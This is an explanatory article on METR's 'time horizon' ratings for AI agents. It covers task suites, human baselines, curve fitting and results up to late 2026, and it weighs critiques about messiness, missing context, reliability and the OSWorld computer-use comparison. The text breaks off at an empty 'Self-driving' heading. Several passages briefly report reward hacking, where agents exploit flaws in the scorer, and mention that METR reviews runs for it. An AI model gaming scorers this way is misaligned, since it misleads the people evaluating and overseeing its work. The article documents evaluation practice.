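# What self-contained text-based task suites miss about AI agents: computer screens, physical tasks and everyday work

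## How text-based task suites measure AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works through a job in many steps. A control program called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line and a file system, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. To compare agents, researchers run them on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. The best-known suites consist largely of programming and related technical work. The agent reads text instructions and works in a terminal, and a program scores the result.

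The most widely quoted ratings come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time, called a "time horizon". Very roughly, an agent has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the *New York Times* has compared the chart of these horizons to Moore's law, and the chart helped start the campaign for slowing AI development.

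Much human work, though, happens in graphical programs, in kitchens and workshops, or among colleagues who share years of background. How far a rating from terminal tasks applies to such work depends a good deal on which tasks METR put into its suite and on what the rating measures.

### One task, start to finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, includes a task called munge_data among its examples. The task is to write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another in JSON, a common text format for structured records. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so whoever does the task has to infer them from example files. People with the right skills take about 56 minutes.

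An agent starts with written instructions and a working directory. Through the terminal, it can list the files, print the examples, write a first version of the script and run it. If the output differs from the example, it can edit the script and try again. It has no graphical interface to navigate and nobody to ask for help. It works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A scoring program then checks the submission.

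People who attempt a task get the same things as the AI agent, which Nguyen and Fithian list as instructions, a field for the solution and a scorer. This shared set-up lets METR compare how long a task takes people with how often AI agents succeed at it.

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how the organisation currently tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, around a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer without doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs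 and several people review them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

### What the suite contains

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take humans between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard machine-learning engineering problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The remaining 66, from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing that took longer.

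Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks that range from three seconds to eight hours. In the three-second task, the agent must pick the shell script from four files, including "run.sh" and "run.txt". A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation. In the eight-hour task, the agent must make an existing Python tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, while keeping all the tool's functions. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around an hour.

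Every task is scored as a pass or a fail, and many tasks naturally have only those two outcomes. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the passing threshold at a human level. For HCAST, this is the target that the human testers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR also designed the tasks to be self-contained, meaning that the instructions and files include everything needed to do them. They require no earlier knowledge of a project and no other people. METR says it did this for fairness. An agent doesn't know a particular company's code or what happened in last week's meeting, so if a task depended on such things, comparing the agent with people who knew them would measure familiarity as well as skill. The tasks also have clear success criteria, because a program can only mark what someone has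 specified in advance.

METR also wants each task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. For METR, a typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

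These suites leave out a large part of ordinary work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) observed that most jobs lasting months require collaboration, while none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. If an agent reached a three-year horizon, its results on the suite would not show whether it would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none. Goals in real work are also more likely to shift or go unstated.

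### Whose hours they are

The accuracy of a time horizon in hours depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. For its timed human attempts, which it calls baselines, METR contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could. The original paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Of these, 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those, or about half, were successful.

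A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the times across the suite about 25% longer.

METR discards failed attempts, on the ground that people often gave up for reasons unconnected with the difficulty of the task. This judgment call shortens the measured task length, because a failed attempt of five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with failures included and got horizons 28 to 47% higher, so this particular choice makes agents look weaker.

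METR has no usable human times for some tasks. In the original suite, it uses researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. In the enlarged suite that METR adopted in January 2026, Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks lack valid human times. These gaps are more common among long tasks, where they matter most. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's testers, like the agents, were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would have been quicker. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour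 task" as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An established member of the team might need only minutes.

### The 50% time horizon

With a human time for every task and a record of passes and fails, METR fits a curve for each agent. It assumes that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, following the S-shaped logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a human. The other two values, β and h, are estimated from the agent's results. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and exp(0) is 1. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, an agent's predicted success depends on the number of doublings between t and h. Going from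 one minute to two therefore has the same effect on the odds as going from four hours to eight.

Some tasks come in families of close variants, and an agent that can do one can usually do the others. METR corrects for this in the fit by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient worked example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's first results for it: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through p = 0.8. At that point the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the formula requires

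β(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

The two lengths are about 2.45 doublings apart, so β is about 0.565. With h and β known, the formula gives a prediction for any length:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

This agent's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. It drops by 14 percentage points when a task is twice as long as the 50% horizon, and is still about one in four at eight hours. Rearranging the formula gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 2 to the power (1.386/β), so the flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across their models, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

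Two numbers describe the whole fitted curve, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, where its predecessor nearly always failed, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon may drop even though the model is no worse on any task. METR therefore cautions against treating the 80% figure as an independent measurement.

The data are insufficient to measure time horizons at higher reliability levels. Extending the GPT-5 curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR estimates that a real measurement would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

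Nguyen and Fithian also question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and it predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but METR's assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding matters most for the history of the chart, because the leading models of 2026 have horizons far above the flat range.

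### Two common misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes human testers, though people often take them to mean how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer builds up in stages, and partly because they have less to look up. But an agent might also run all night on a two-hour task and never get it right. METR describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

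The "50%" is also easy to misread. It is an average over many tasks of about the same length, and those tasks differ a lot in how well they suit a given model, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on every attempt at every two-hour task. METR has published the breakdown for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

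If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, four tries would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. With the pattern METR found, a third of the tasks would stay unsolved however often the user tried again, and a first failure suggests the task may be one of them. Task length is a poor guide to which third a task falls into, since all these tasks take people about equally long.

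Even when interpreted correctly, a time horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Results up to late 2026

In the original paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). By the end of 2025 the suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and METR replaced it in January 2026.

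The new version, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, in most cases because a description had confused people, a scorer contained errors or agents could cheat too easily. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer went from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. Four of them show how far the numbers moved, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

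| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by more than an hour, or 55%, although the model had not changed. The rise came mainly from METR's changes to the set of tasks and partly from random variation between runs. Nearly all the new estimates fall inside the old intervals, so METR had not misstated its uncertainty. But anyone who had quoted the old figure of "2 hours 17 minutes" as a fixed property of GPT-5 had read too much into it. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that the choice of tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction.

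Newer models soon became hard to measure with the larger suite too. Locating the 50% point of a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest agents failed very few tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally and described the benchmark as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

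On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The paper found that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR also tested models on more open-ended research work that requires judgment, and they did less well.

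Horizons measured on the new tasks should not be compared directly with the older figures, since the January revision had already shown that changing the tasks can change the measured horizons. Even so, horizons are clearly rising. In January, Cotra guessed that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would fall short of about 15 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered these software forecasts much too conservative.

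The doubling time is probably more reliable than any single horizon. A suite with too many easy tasks raises every model's horizon but leaves the rate of growth about the same, which is why Kwa and colleagues put more trust in the trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend.

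Recent growth looks faster than the long-run trend. METR used the January suite to estimate doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Both are well below the original paper's seven months. The original suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks.

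## Arguments that self-contained tasks overstate autonomy

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily take over a day of somebody's job. METR gives three reasons on its results page: the human testers knew less about their tasks than an employee would, most of the tasks are in software, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no algorithm can score. Some critics argue that time horizons are a poor guide even to software work.

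At least six features of the suite could make agents look more able to work alone than they are. Much of the debate treats these as a single fault, "unrealistic tasks", but evidence about one may not apply to the others.

| Feature of the suite | How it could inflate a rating | What would show that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only input | Agents never have to find anything on a screen or in a room | Agents do worse when the same job has to go through a graphical program |
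| Narrow subject matter | Software may be a field where agents are unusually strong | Horizons in other fields come out shorter by the same method |
| Missing context | Testers start as outsiders and work slowly, so tasks look long | Insiders finish the same tasks far faster, and agents do no better than outsiders |
| Clear goals | Nobody has to work out what a client really wants | Agents fail, and people cope, when instructions leave part of the goal unstated |
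| Automated scoring | Programs may pass poor work, and developers can train models on similar tasks | Experts reject passing work, or agents lag on tasks that only a person can judge |
| No other people | Agents never negotiate, hand work over or face a rival | Agents do worse when a colleague holds some of the information |

### Text and software

According to Kwa and colleagues, HCAST's designers made most of its tasks solvable without vision, partly because current models are relatively better at text. They report that an agent can solve every task by editing text from the command line, so none requires a mouse. An agent's rating on the suite therefore probably overstates its ability to do screen-based work, though it is unclear by how much.

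The choice of subject can do just as much to make AI agents look more autonomous than they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives an example from Tamay Besiroglu. If researchers in the early 1990s had measured time horizons on chess, they would have credited computers with horizons of hours or even days. The conversion from chess strength to hours is speculative, but it would have been wrong to infer that those computers could do a day's office work. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software accounts for an even smaller share.

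METR's defence is that it built the suite for a narrower purpose. Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that could inform safety precautions, so they chose tasks that use the skills of software engineers and researchers. They thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. An agent could do much of that research from a terminal, so a suite for tracking this risk need not include physical tasks. This is a good answer to complaints about coverage, but it doesn't justify quoting the horizon as a measure of AI in general. It also doesn't answer the objection that the tasks lack unclear goals and dependence on context, since AI research has plenty of both.

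### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure several of these features together. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. These include an environment that changes while the agent does nothing, irreversible mistakes, scoring criteria that the instructions only partly state, and real-time coordination with others. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and a task's score is the number of factors present.

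The suite's tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. By that estimate, no task in the suite is as messy as writing a good research paper, a kind of work that the suite's results are often used to forecast.

One analysis separated messiness from length by taking each HCAST task's actual success rate and subtracting the rate predicted from its length, then regressing the difference on the task's messiness score. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower (b = −0.081), and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251). The regression line implies that a task with a messiness score of 8 has a success rate about 39 points below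 that of an equally long task with the average score. For a research paper that scores 15, the implied drop is 96 points, which exceeds most agents' success rates. The line only roughly summarizes the tasks in the suite and can't predict how agents would do on much messier work.

The regression may also exaggerate the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they thought would matter to AI performance, so the factors partly reflect the weaknesses of the models they knew. They expected the messiness scores to predict performance less well for models released much later.

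The researchers also made one task messier. The agent had to find a fact in a collection of documents, and in the altered version they scrambled the folder and file names and gave less guidance about where to look. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is only one task and one model, but it suggests that changes that slow people down don't always make agents fail more often.

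*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* also tests which features make tasks hard for AI, using yes-or-no factors based on popular theories, and finds little signal. The author suggests that the factors may have been too crude, or that noise in the task scores may have hidden real effects. For instance, a model that cheats gets zero even if it could have solved the task honestly.

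The main reply to the messiness argument is that agents have improved about as much on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau among the messier tasks. If messiness lowers success rates without slowing progress, it delays a given ability by a limited amount. Kwa and colleagues calculated when agents would reach a horizon of one working month, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the time it takes for horizons to double would delay it by 4.8 years.

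Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws the opposite lesson from the same data. No model in METR's original analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The messier tasks also tend to be longer, so agents would do worse on them even if messiness had no effect. But Witkin is right that an employer deciding what to delegate today needs to know the current success rate on realistic work, and it is little help to know that agents are improving at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The evidence on trends also includes no tasks with a messiness score above 8, so it can't show that agents are improving at the same rate on work as messy as a research project.

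### Missing context

METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its own code is the best direct evidence on context. The researchers took five real issues from an internal repository and gave them to three models from 2024. Maintainers then reviewed the work by hand, as they would a colleague's. They gave 1 to a change they could accept as it was, 0.75 to one with small flaws, 0.25 to one that needed corrections first and 0 to one that was fundamentally wrong. Three of the issues show how varied the results were:

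| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | GPT-4o, average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average score | o1, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min, 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Change how a statistical resampling step weights its data | 20 min | 113 min, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

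Adding comments was the simplest job for the maintainers, but none of the models managed it in about 30 attempts. These failures would have been surprising if METR had used the maintainers' times, which would make this a five-minute task. METR used the contractor's time of an hour and a half instead, and failures on a task that long are about what one would expect from those models.

METR replies that people without context are slow too, so it is fair to compare agents with them. The overall success rates in the experiment support this, but agents and contractors had trouble for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to look up what a program or statistical method was. The models had knowledge of the tools but handled the larger context of a real codebase poorly. Contractors usually fill some of these gaps after a few weeks on the job, but the experiment did not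 test whether agents would too. The time comparison covers only four issues, so its range of 5 to 18 times is rough at best.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* recommends testing agents in settings that demand a lot of context and comparing them with people who have that context. This test would help a company judge whether an agent could replace an experienced employee.

Context also helps explain why people still do many short tasks themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Most emails take well under an hour to write, and language models write fluent ones in seconds, so a one-hour horizon might suggest that AI should already have taken over writing them. Epoch AI looked at several received emails and considered what an AI would have needed to know to answer them. To reply to a message about a possible job, it would have needed to know whether the recipient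 was interested and when they were free. To reply to a follow-up to a conversation, it would have needed to know what the two people had discussed. People asking for career advice wanted to know what working at Epoch was like from the inside.

Epoch AI calls such tasks "bundled" because the writing depends on knowledge and preferences that the person has built up elsewhere. It is easy to give an agent access to a calendar, but giving it access to past conversations could mean routinely recording them, which would create privacy and security problems. Splitting jobs into smaller pieces doesn't help much either, because each piece depends on what came before it. Otherwise, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy.

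The email example is mostly about access to information. An agent with the same notes and calendar as the recipient might write a good reply, but Epoch AI did not test this. So the example suggests that automation will lag behind the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings overstate the agents' skill.

### Training on whatever a program can grade

Automatically scored tasks may overstate real-world performance even when they are better written. Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, described the problem in a January 2026 note for METR. AI companies train models extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Any task that a program can grade could therefore also be used for training. To avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, METR would have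 to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, and Kwa thinks that would be hard to do.

This kind of inflation can happen without cheating. A company that has never seen METR's tasks may still train its models on thousands of similar ones, with clear instructions and a definite pass mark. The models would then be genuinely good at the tasks in the suite, but it would be a mistake to expect the same ability in work that companies can't easily grade.

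METR's choice of tasks may add to this overstatement. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. Models should do badly on a new suite built this way at first and then improve quickly, partly because its designers left out the tasks they expected models to keep failing. METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that selection bias is possible.

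More generally, automatic scoring may favor problems close to existing knowledge over those where much of the work is finding the right question, because whoever writes the scoring program must already know what a correct solution looks like. There are clear exceptions, since a program can check a proof of a conjecture that nobody has yet proved.

Witkin also suggests that models may have memorised some answers. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions, and that the tasks in another ten were public but their solutions were not. Memorised solutions would raise scores on some tasks and not others, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the experiment with METR's own code, the issues were not public and the models still did about as well as the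 contractors' times predicted, but there were too few issues to rule out a moderate effect from memorisation.

A better way to test the training argument is to give agents work that a program can't grade, as METR did for its November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak results would be expected if training favours gradable tasks, but they don't prove that it does, because designing a useful evaluation may simply be difficult. A human success rate on the same assignment would help to separate the two explanations. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program grades it.

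### Why half the time is often not enough

Even on realistic tasks, a 50% success rate may be of little use. According to Kwa's note, some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect.

A simple calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that a correct result saves one hour and an unnoticed error costs 49 hours to put right. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegation breaks even when

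p × 1 = (1 − p) × 49,

which gives p = 0.98. At 50%, an average pair of tasks would save one hour and cost 49. On the curve for GPT-5, a success rate of 98% corresponds to tasks of only a little over one minute. That figure is an extrapolation, but the safe range for unchecked work is clearly much shorter than the model's 50% horizon of more than two hours.

The time needed to check an agent's work can determine whether using the agent saves time overall. In the experiment with METR's code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a submission. If a job takes a maintainer 20 minutes and an agent succeeds half the time, checking the agent's work and redoing it if it fails takes the maintainer an average of 3.5 + 10 = 13.5 minutes, which saves about a third of the time. For a five-minute job with the same checking time, the average is six minutes, so doing the job without the agent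 would be quicker. A 50% horizon is therefore most useful for work that takes a long time to do and little time to check. Kwa also warns that halving the number of times a person has to step in might not halve the person's work, since the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

People make mistakes too, and a fair comparison would allow for that. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the testers in the same way as for the models and got about an hour and a half, even though METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because some testers lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on to tasks likely to pay more.

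*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures models relative to these human results, and its horizons rise much more steeply than METR's. If the pay scheme caused many of the human failures, this comparison overstates the models' ability. But it also shows that requiring a 98% success rate from an agent is unfair unless the person it replaces would reach a similar rate.

### The human times and the scale

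Witkin's harshest criticism is of how METR measured the time people need for each task. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks, and the original suite had about three successful attempts per task. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work, because only the fastest tester on each task received the bonus for speed. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. These problems would make the tasks look longer than they are, and so make the agents look more capable than they are.

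Witkin argues that such errors could distort the trend, despite the usual reply that they affect every model alike. Experts might cut the time needed for long tasks much more than for short ones, in which case the true trend would be slower than METR's. Witkin adds that METR's published intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times and would be enormous if they included it. ErnestScribbler has since included it, and the intervals became only 14% wider. That result answers the claim about random error but doesn't settle the worry about expertise, because a statistical correction can't show how quickly people who never took part would have done the tasks.

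Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions METR's time-horizon scale. METR's chart shows exponential growth, but plotting the share of tasks each model completes, from the same results, gives roughly straight lines. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of tasks completed. Lewis suggests that the exponential arises because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. If read literally, the horizon also has the strange implication that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

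Lewis also suspects that combining two sets of tasks contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Around that time, models had little room left to improve on SWAA's single-step tasks, so further gains had to come from HCAST, where an agent must get many steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 independent steps in 36% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 67%, whereas on a single-step task the same improvement adds only three percentage points. METR's trend could therefore steepen without any change in the underlying rate of progress.

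These points affect how much better one model is than another, but not how the models rank or which tasks each can do. Readers can still use METR's results to judge whether agents can complete day-long programming tasks, but not to conclude that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

### Projects far longer than the horizon

Some agents have succeeded at real projects much longer than their measured horizons, which would be surprising if self-contained tasks simply overstated autonomy. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and ported a large game. Each would have taken a person working alone weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra estimated that agents already had horizons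 of more than 100 hours on such work.

These projects all had unusually precise specifications. METR's own tasks are less exact, and Cotra thinks the extra precision is why the agents did so much better than their ratings implied. The examples are evidence against a general claim that the ratings are too high, but they partly support the critics, because if a very clear goal can lengthen an agent's horizon so much, a vague one may well shorten it.

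Long projects may also be easier than their length suggests because people can divide them. Splitting a one-hour debugging task among programmers isn't useful, but a team can split a month of work and nearly always splits a year of work. Cotra suggests that agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because teammates rely on a shared understanding that their written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

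## Comparing time horizons across existing benchmarks

One way to check whether software tasks make AI agents look more capable than they are is to calculate time horizons in other fields, as Kwa and Cheng did for METR in July 2025. They found, in an often-repeated figure, that horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs through the screen as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

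Kwa and Cheng fitted METR's horizon model to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Because they ran almost no new tests, they could make a broad comparison with little effort, but the data that other researchers had happened to publish limited the quality of each horizon.

### Two ways to fit the curve

METR's success curve has two unknowns, the horizon h and the slope β. When a benchmark's results were split by task or difficulty, Kwa and Cheng estimated both by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable.

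Results split by task length are enough to estimate a time horizon. Suppose, for example, that an agent passes 70% of tasks that take people 10 minutes and 40% of tasks that take them 80 minutes. The logarithm of its odds of success falls by 1.25 over three doublings of length, so β is about 0.42, and the curve crosses 50% at about 41 minutes.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage for each agent. That isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, β, because a long horizon with one slope may predict the same average score as a shorter horizon with another. In these cases, Kwa and Cheng assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon at which the predicted average matched the actual score. METR's original software results imply similar slopes, of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

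Some evidence supports giving all agents the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual model, which fits a separate slope for each AI, with a version that fits one slope for all of them. The shared-slope version did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. But the test used only METR's software tasks, so it doesn't show that a slope fitted to software tasks also fits tasks involving spreadsheets and web forms.

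### The OSWorld calculation

The computer-use figure relies heavily on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 mostly short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had computer science students attempt every task. The students had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Their median time per task was 111.94 seconds, and they completed 72.36% of the tasks.

Epoch AI put the best agents of 2025 at a little over 40%. A score of 42% is enough to reproduce the result in simplified form.

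The first step corrects the human time for failures. If 72.36% of attempts succeed and each takes about as long as the others, getting one success takes an average of 1/0.7236, or 1.38, attempts. The adjusted task length is therefore

t = 111.94 / 0.7236 ≈ 155 seconds.

The next step is to find the horizon at which an agent would succeed on 42% of tasks of that length. Rearranging METR's formula gives

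log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With p = 0.42 and β = 0.6, the last term is about −0.54. The horizon is a little over half a doubling below the task length:

h ≈ 155 × 2^(−0.54) ≈ 107 seconds, or 1.8 minutes.

Software horizons at the time were roughly 100 minutes, so the ratio is about 56.

The full calculation uses the whole spread of task lengths, because the success curve bends and average success across all tasks can differ from success at the median length. Xie and colleagues give enough detail for a rough check. About 29% of OSWorld's tasks took people less than a minute, 40% took one to three minutes, and 30% took longer, with a significant number at 15 minutes or more. If we guess that the typical times in these groups were 40, 104 and 400 seconds, a 42% average success rate again implies a horizon of about 1.8 minutes. Using only the median therefore seems to make little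 difference here.

The correction for failures matters more. It adds 38% to every OSWorld task time, whereas METR's software times exclude failed attempts. Including them would raise the software horizons by 28 to 47%, based on ErnestScribbler's figures, and widen the ratio from 56 to between 72 and 83.

### Science, mathematics and programming

Time horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were in the same broad range as those on METR's software suite. In its January 2026 note, METR describes the mathematics horizons as fairly similar to the software ones. The software suite's result was therefore not an outlier among intellectual tasks, which weakens the suspicion that AI agents are unusually good at software engineering, as computers in the 1990s were at chess.

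Agreement among science and mathematics benchmarks doesn't remove the suspicion altogether, because their questions share most of the features that critics dislike in METR's tasks. It is good evidence about self-contained intellectual problems but weak evidence about other work.

The minutes also mean different things in different domains. In competition mathematics, the adjustment for human failures can be far larger than in OSWorld. A question that takes 20 minutes and that only one contestant in ten solves counts as 200 minutes long, though nobody spends 200 minutes on it. An agent with a horizon of that length has shown that it can solve problems most people can't, but not that it can stay on task for a three-hour job.

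### Self-driving

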